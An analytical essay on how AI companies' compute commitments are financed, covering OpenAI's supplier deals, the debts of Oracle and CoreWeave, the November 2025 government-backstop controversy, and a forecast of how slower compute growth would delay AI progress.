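A stronger criticism is that too much depends on OpenAI. It accounts for a little under half of Oracle's future contract revenue. In autumn 2025 it accounted for about 40% of CoreWeave's, or $22 billion out of roughly $56 billion.

Defenders of the deals reply that equity is a relatively safe way to finance a risky customer. OpenAI never has to repay Nvidia's $30 billion, so a bad year would reduce the value of Nvidia's stake in OpenAI without pushing OpenAI into default, whereas a loan of the same size could bankrupt it. This is a good defense of Nvidia's investment, but it offers little reassurance about Oracle and CoreWeave, which have borrowed to build capacity and owe their lenders fixed payments.

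Some suppliers have also made promises that are more like debt. At the end of June 2026, AMD had guaranteed up to $4.1 billion of data-centre leases for its commercial partners, for terms of up to 15 years. It typically has to pay if a partner defaults, and it may receive warrants for taking this risk. If AI companies ran short of money, AMD could lose sales and have to pay its partners' rent at the same time.

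Suppliers are now financing customers other than OpenAI. AMD agreed to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of chips and invest up to $5 billion in it (Lilly, 2026, *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal*). It also planned to put $1 billion into a share offering by Meta, after Nvidia had put in $3 billion (Dina, 2026, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*). These investments make the suppliers less dependent on OpenAI but more dependent on overall AI spending.

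### Share prices, debt and the telecoms comparison

The third objection is that share prices and borrowing depend on the same forecast of demand for AI. AMD's warrant, which covers 160 million shares, is an example. Before the OpenAI deal, AMD's shares traded at about $165, which made those shares worth $26 billion. By November 2026 they were worth about three times as much. A higher share price makes it easier for OpenAI to afford AMD's chips, and large orders from OpenAI support the share price.

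This also works in reverse. AMD's shares had risen above $600 by early October, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*, but a month later they were almost 20% lower. If investors lose faith in AI, OpenAI's warrant will lose value just as it becomes harder to raise money elsewhere. OpenAI could then buy all six gigawatts without earning the final batch of shares.

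Vendor financing, in which a seller helps its customer pay, is an old practice that carmakers use when they lend to car buyers. It is now common among chip companies too. Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment, and the chip designer Marvell gave Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares, Colliander reported. A car buyer usually repays the loan from a salary unrelated to car sales, but OpenAI's ability to pay depends on demand for AI, as does the value of its suppliers' shares.

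Lending to customers caused problems for telecoms equipment makers around 2000. Lucent, one of the largest, had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees. In 1998 it agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young wireless company that bought Lucent's equipment and services. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. A US appeals court later upheld a finding that Lucent had pressured Winstar into buying equipment it did not yet need, so that Lucent could report more revenue.

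Nvidia is in a better position than Lucent was. Lucent lent its customers money, whereas Nvidia has mostly bought shares in its customer, which has billions of dollars in revenue and uses the equipment. Oracle and CoreWeave fit the comparison better, because they resemble the telecoms operators that borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, much of which sat unused for years after the crash. Their position is worse in one respect, because a chip with a five-year life would lose most of its value if it stood idle for three years, while unused fibre could still be put to use a decade later.

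### The debts of OpenAI's partners

OpenAI had no debt of its own in March 2026, but its partners have taken on debt that depends on it. In November 2025 the Financial Times counted about $96 billion of such debt (Edwards, 2025, *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt*). That figure included $38 billion in loans that Oracle, the data-centre developer Vantage and their banks were still negotiating. Of the other $58 billion, SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed $30 billion, and the investment firm Blue Owl and the developer Crusoe had borrowed $28 billion.

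Oracle has since raised another $20 billion by selling debt and shares. On 20 November 2026 it said that the OpenAI contract is fully funded. The statement, which Dina reproduced, includes vendor financing in that funding. Suppliers are therefore helping to finance both OpenAI and Oracle, its biggest landlord.

Oracle's plan to stop burning cash relies heavily on OpenAI's payments. Oracle expects positive free cash flow from December 2027, when the second half of its 2028 financial year begins, and is aiming for more than $30 billion in the 2029 financial year. The OpenAI contract averages $60 billion a year. If OpenAI paid only half of that, the $30 billion shortfall could wipe out Oracle's free cash flow unless it found other customers or cut its costs.

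CoreWeave had less room for error, at least in autumn 2025. It owed $14 billion and had agreed to another $39.1 billion of future data-centre leases, but expected only about $5 billion of revenue that year. Its $56 billion of contracted future revenue, which included $22 billion from OpenAI, was barely more than the $53 billion it owed or had promised to pay.

Lenders had noticed the risk, as the prices of credit default swaps show. These swaps are insurance that pays out if a borrower defaults. In November 2025, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt cost about $640,000 a year, compared with about $104,000 for Oracle's, based on Deutsche Bank figures that Edwards quoted. If lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, those prices imply a yearly chance of default of about 11% for CoreWeave and just under 2% for Oracle. Investors' actual estimates were probably lower, because sellers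 of the insurance also charge for taking on the risk.

### The case for a bubble and the case against

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told the Financial Times in October 2025 that OpenAI was in no position to make commitments on this scale. He thought the deals were a way to give large companies a stake in OpenAI's success. OpenAI has kept paying since, but its largest contract, with Oracle, hasn't started yet, so Luria's argument is still largely untested. The funding gap that HSBC found supports it.

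The argument for a wider bubble is that other companies' borrowing and sales depend on OpenAI's promises. Oracle counts the promised rent as future revenue and borrows to build data centers. Its chip orders raise Nvidia's sales and share price, and high share prices help all the companies involved raise more money. If OpenAI's revenue falls well short of its forecast, chip orders, share prices and fundraising could all fall at once. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in November 2026 and warned that stress in one area was more likely to spread. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. In 2025, the five biggest had taken on $121 billion of new debt by late November, already more than four times their recent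 average.

HSBC's analysts were optimistic about AI as a whole, despite the gap they found at OpenAI. They argued that a few hundredths of a percentage point of extra growth, in a world economy of more than $110 trillion, could far exceed spending that now looks unreasonable. If AI raised growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, output would be about $55 billion higher in the first year and $440 billion higher in the eighth. The total over eight years would be about $2 trillion, more than Altman's $1.4 trillion. But much of the benefit would go to the people and businesses that use AI, so the companies that built the data centres, and their lenders, could still lose money.

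Revenue is better evidence that customers will pay. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Together, Anthropic and OpenAI took in about $27 billion that quarter, more than five times as much as a year before. Anthropic's growth was slowing, but demand on this scale is hard to explain as suppliers' own money coming back to them.

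These figures suggest that OpenAI could have committed to too much capacity even if the industry as a whole has not built too much. If customers are moving to Anthropic or Google, those companies will need more capacity, and OpenAI's landlords may be able to let data centres to them. In the rents that Cape Fear Advisors found, the shortest contracts cost about three times as much per gigawatt as OpenAI's contract with Oracle, which suggests that capacity is scarce. But rents would probably fall if OpenAI gave up several gigawatts at once. If overall demand for AI fell short of expectations, the landlords might not find other tenants.

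### The share falls of 4 December 2026

Investors had to weigh these possibilities when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets. Deutscher and EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026) reported these share price changes for the next day.

| Company | Change | Position |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | −12% | Rents capacity to OpenAI |
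| Nebius and Iren | −11% each | Compete with CoreWeave |
| Oracle | −9% | Has OpenAI's largest contract |
| Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom | About −8% each | Have chip deals with OpenAI |
| Anthropic | +4% | Competes with OpenAI |

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell only 1.5%. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

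Nvidia's fall is poor evidence of a link with OpenAI, because Huang had faced a hostile Senate hearing the day before and news came out the same day that Nvidia would probably file its quarterly report late. That news may have lowered other chip makers' shares too. The falls in Oracle and CoreWeave are better evidence, because both companies depend heavily on OpenAI's rent and their shares fell further than Nvidia's. But both are also deeply in debt, and shares in heavily indebted companies tend to fall further in any sell-off. The link looks more convincing because all three companies' shares had also fallen in October after OpenAI gave investors a lower revenue figure than they had expected, according to *Nvidia, Oracle und CoreWeave fallen* (2026).

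Anthropic's rise fits the view that OpenAI is losing business to competitors. But shares in Nebius and Iren fell almost as far as CoreWeave's, which suggests investors were not sure that those competitors would take up the spare capacity. Some investors may have feared a glut of data centres, or simply sold everything connected with AI infrastructure.

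## Government support or slower AI development if private money runs short

If investors stopped covering OpenAI's losses, the company could seek public money or use less compute. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of public money at a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November 2025.

### The backstop remark

Friar wanted banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance chips, and spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to a transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025). When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly." But asked whether anything tangible was in the works, she said there was "nothing to announce". She seems to have been describing help that OpenAI would welcome, with no deal under negotiation.

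Under a government loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. Friar said it would cut the cost of financing and raise the "loan to value", the share of an asset's price that lenders are willing to lend. Lenders normally charge extra for the risk of default. They also lend less than the asset is worth, so that they can recover most of their money by selling it. Lenders are cautious about chips, which lose value quickly, but a government guarantee would give them much less reason to be.

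The figures in this example are invented. A company borrows to buy $100 million of chips, then defaults before repaying any of the loan, and the chips sell for $30 million.

| | Without a guarantee | With a full guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | $60 million at 10% | $85 million at 5% |
| Company's own money | $40 million | $15 million |
| Interest in the first year | $6 million | $4.25 million |
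| Company's loss after default | $40 million | $15 million |
| Lender's loss | $30 million | None |
| Taxpayers' loss | None | $55 million |

With a government guarantee, the company borrows more and pays less interest. If it still put in $40 million of its own money, it could buy about $267 million of chips, so guarantees could lead to much more building as well as cheaper building. The direct benefit would usually go to OpenAI's landlords, which borrow to build the data centres. OpenAI would gain if they charged it lower rents.

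Friar withdrew the remark that night. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that her use of the word had "muddied the point" (Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He said the United States had at least five major companies building frontier models, the most capable AI models of the time, and that "if one fails, others will take its place" (ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*).

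Later on 6 November, Altman wrote that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", and that if the company failed to fix its own mistakes, "we should fail", according to AFP's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* (2025). He supported some other uses of public money. He said governments could build and own computing capacity, as long as they kept the profits, and that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. On 7 November, unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop for AI companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

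### What OpenAI had asked for

Critics soon found a letter that seemed to contradict Altman. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), had sent it on 27 October to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Most of the letter is about electricity, permits and training workers, but it also contains several requests for financial support.

| Support requested | Intended recipients |
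|---|---|
| A wider Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for chip factories | Chip makers' suppliers, makers of grid components, makers of AI servers, and AI data centres |
| Grants, cost-sharing, loans or loan guarantees | Manufacturers, especially of metals, chip materials and grid equipment such as transformers |
| Existing federal loans and grants | Builders of high-voltage transmission lines |
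| A national reserve of copper, aluminium, rare earths and chip materials | American producers, who would gain a more certain market |

Altman's denial is consistent with this letter, in which OpenAI did not request loan guarantees for data centres. But OpenAI did request a tax credit for them, and Altman repeated that request on 7 November, according to DZRH News' *OpenAI's Altman urges US to expand Chips Act tax credit* (2025). PYMNTS reported that he told critics that helping to build a domestic supply chain was "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI".

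Altman is right that loan guarantees for factories and for data centres expose taxpayers to different risks. If the government guaranteed a transformer factory's loan, taxpayers would lose money if the factory failed, but a transformer maker can also sell to electricity companies that have nothing to do with AI. A guarantee for a data centre built for OpenAI would expose taxpayers to OpenAI's finances. Chip factories fall between the two, because they have other customers but AI now drives much of their growth. Support for manufacturers would also help OpenAI's competitors.

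The distinction is weaker for the tax credit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) put the credit at 35% and said the administration would have to work with Congress to expand it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a page of research summaries, puts the cost of building a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. If all of that qualified, the credit would be worth about $13 billion per gigawatt, or $133 billion for the 10 gigawatts that OpenAI had contracted in the United States by April 2026. The data centres' owners would claim it, and OpenAI would benefit to the extent that they lowered its rent. The government would pay the credit whether or not OpenAI survived and would owe nothing more if the company failed, so the credit isn't a backstop, though it could still be worth more to OpenAI than a guarantee.

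The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025) argued that even loans or guarantees for the whole sector would shift risk to the public, and that a dominant company like OpenAI would benefit most. Such support would still shift risk to the public, but it is less certain that OpenAI would benefit most now that Anthropic has higher revenue.

### Warren's letters

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, suspected that OpenAI was trying to make itself too important to fail. In a letter of 18 November 2025, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she asked Sacks and Kratsios whether they had discussed or prepared any support for AI companies. She also accused OpenAI of requesting loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act that "could prop up its risky investments in commercial data centers". Her accusation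 goes further than Lehane's letter, which named the Act as a source of money for manufacturers.

Sacks had still not replied when Warren (2026) wrote to Altman on 28 January. She pointed out that his denial covered OpenAI's own data centres but did not rule out loans and guarantees for the whole industry. She quoted another OpenAI letter, from March 2025, that called for "[t]ax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure. That wording is broader than the October request and is better evidence for her case. She asked Altman whether OpenAI stood by its October letter, what talks it had held about guarantees, and what it would do if its models stopped improving.

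Altman had until 13 February to answer, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. The financing OpenAI and Oracle have announced since then came from investors, lenders and suppliers.

Sacks's refusal may not settle what a government would do in a crisis. He argued that other AI companies could replace one that failed. But if OpenAI's failure also threatened Oracle, CoreWeave and their lenders, the government might want to protect the financial system even if it did not care which AI company survived. It could then lend to Oracle, CoreWeave or their banks and let OpenAI's shareholders lose everything. That would be consistent with Altman's statement that OpenAI should be allowed to fail.

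### What OpenAI would cut

Without public money, OpenAI would have to buy less compute. Friar suggested in November 2025 that the company could invest less if it needed to break even. HSBC's analysts thought the larger suppliers might let OpenAI reduce its commitments. Nvidia has since settled for half the capacity in its letter of intent. Microsoft has a contract, but it also owned about 27% of OpenAI when Warren wrote her second letter, so it would lose money if it pushed OpenAI into bankruptcy. Oracle is less able to make concessions because of its own debts.

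The effect on AI development would depend on which uses of compute OpenAI cut. OpenAI uses compute to train models, answer users' requests and run experiments that show which training methods work. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on cloud computing in 2024, of which about $2 billion went on serving users and $5 billion on research and development. Around $500 million, or 10% of the research budget, went on the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. Epoch AI later explained that the rest of the research budget went on experiments, generating training data and other research. These estimates rest partly on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the end of the year. They probably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

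Research's share of OpenAI's compute spending appears to have fallen from about 70% to a little over half in 2025. Spending on research compute rose to a projected $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, while media reports put OpenAI's total cloud spending at $16 billion.

Because final training runs are a small part of the budget, OpenAI could probably still finish its next model after a large cut. Experiments, the biggest research cost, would be harder to protect. With fewer experiments, OpenAI would find improvements more slowly, and the effect might show only in later models. If it cut service to users instead, it would lose some of the revenue it needs.

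OpenAI has already made such choices because capacity was scarce. In spring 2026 it dropped its Sora video model, partly to free compute, and set new daily limits for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). Anthropic and Google also restricted use. A shortage of money would force the same kind of rationing, but only at the companies that ran short.

### A forecast of the delay

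*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures progress by the "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. The research organisation METR found that the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

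Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, E is the compute used for experiments, and A measures how efficiently algorithms use training compute. In the first equation, better algorithms have the same effect as more training compute. The second equation describes how experiments improve algorithms. The constant λ sets how much it helps to run more experiments, and β sets how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as algorithms improve.

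After a short adjustment, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If the time horizon also rises as a fixed power γ of A × C, then:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, training compute (C) and experiment compute (E) grow at the same rate. The time horizon then grows in proportion to research compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon. Four doublings, enough to go from 10-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, would take 56 months instead of 28.

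Whitfill and his co-authors checked part of the model on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family vary in size but were trained in much the same way, so differences in compute should explain most of the differences in time horizon. A single straight line on logarithmic scales explained about 91% of the variation within the groups of results, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. But two families are a small sample, and the gains from compute seemed to level off slightly in the largest models.

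For the forecast, the researchers used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information published in September 2025. Under those projections, OpenAI's compute would grow at about its historical rate until 2028, then more slowly. The researchers assumed that after 2030 it would keep growing at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030, and that the computation chips provide per dollar would keep rising at its historical pace.

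| Milestone | Delay compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Tasks of one week at 50% reliability | About 2 years |
| Tasks of one month at 50% reliability | About 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| Tasks of one month at 80% reliability | About 7 years |

The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress would have to come after 2028. If the gains from compute level off, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

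These delays assume that OpenAI spends everything it projected. They occur because its planned spending grows more slowly towards the end of the decade, and a shortage of money would add to them. However, the projections are more than a year old, and OpenAI's plans have grown since. Its compute spending was not slowing in 2026, when it had committed about $50 billion, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

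The most questionable assumption is that only compute limits research. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would then cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the main model excludes the possibility that AI systems could do research well enough to speed up progress without more compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the time-horizon trend, predicts substantial automation of AI research once systems can handle tasks that take people tens of hours. It also predicts that limits on compute will slow progress only "somewhat", partly because companies would invest more in better algorithms. If this is right, seven years is an overestimate of the delay. Whitfill and his co-authors call their scenario primarily illustrative.

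### Whether the frontier would slow too

Cuts to OpenAI's computing plans would slow progress in the world's best AI models only if no one else used the capacity. Others already used most of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used about 10% to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Capacity can move between competitors. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's xAI, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. By May, the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year, so data-centre owners would probably have found other tenants if OpenAI had cut back then. Some of OpenAI's capacity would be harder to transfer. Chips made to its own design, for instance, may be less useful to a company whose software runs on Nvidia chips.

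Anthropic seems able to use more computing capacity. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to a November summary by Epoch AI. The two companies' best models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, according to its *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). If OpenAI fell behind, Anthropic could therefore keep building more capable models, perhaps with some of the chips OpenAI had given up. Research would become somewhat less varied, and Anthropic might feel less pressure to release new models quickly.

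Better algorithms could replace some of the lost compute. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. But researchers need compute to find and test these improvements. If OpenAI cut its experiments, its algorithms would improve more slowly, unless it could learn from its competitors.

Chip production may limit the leading companies even if they have enough money. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep growing that fast only while their share of the world's chips increases. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the computing power of chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every nine months. Whitfill and his co-authors found that OpenAI's research compute and the time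 horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. If research compute doubled only every nine months, their model implies that the time horizon would also double about every nine months, instead of every seven. Four doublings would then take 36 months instead of 28.

A general credit squeeze would be more serious than trouble at OpenAI alone, because competitors would also struggle to pay for the spare capacity. Even the largest technology companies now have less money to spare. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. In August, it concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Anthropic's $81 billion share offering in November supports this, but OpenAI's difficulty in raising $20 billion suggests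 the conclusion doesn't apply to every company.

If private money ran short, AI progress would probably slow gradually. Companies could still train new models on the chips they had already installed, and Epoch AI notes that the world's stock of compute could grow for years even if annual spending stayed flat. Google would be better placed to continue than OpenAI because it owns about a quarter of the world's AI chips and earns money from other businesses.
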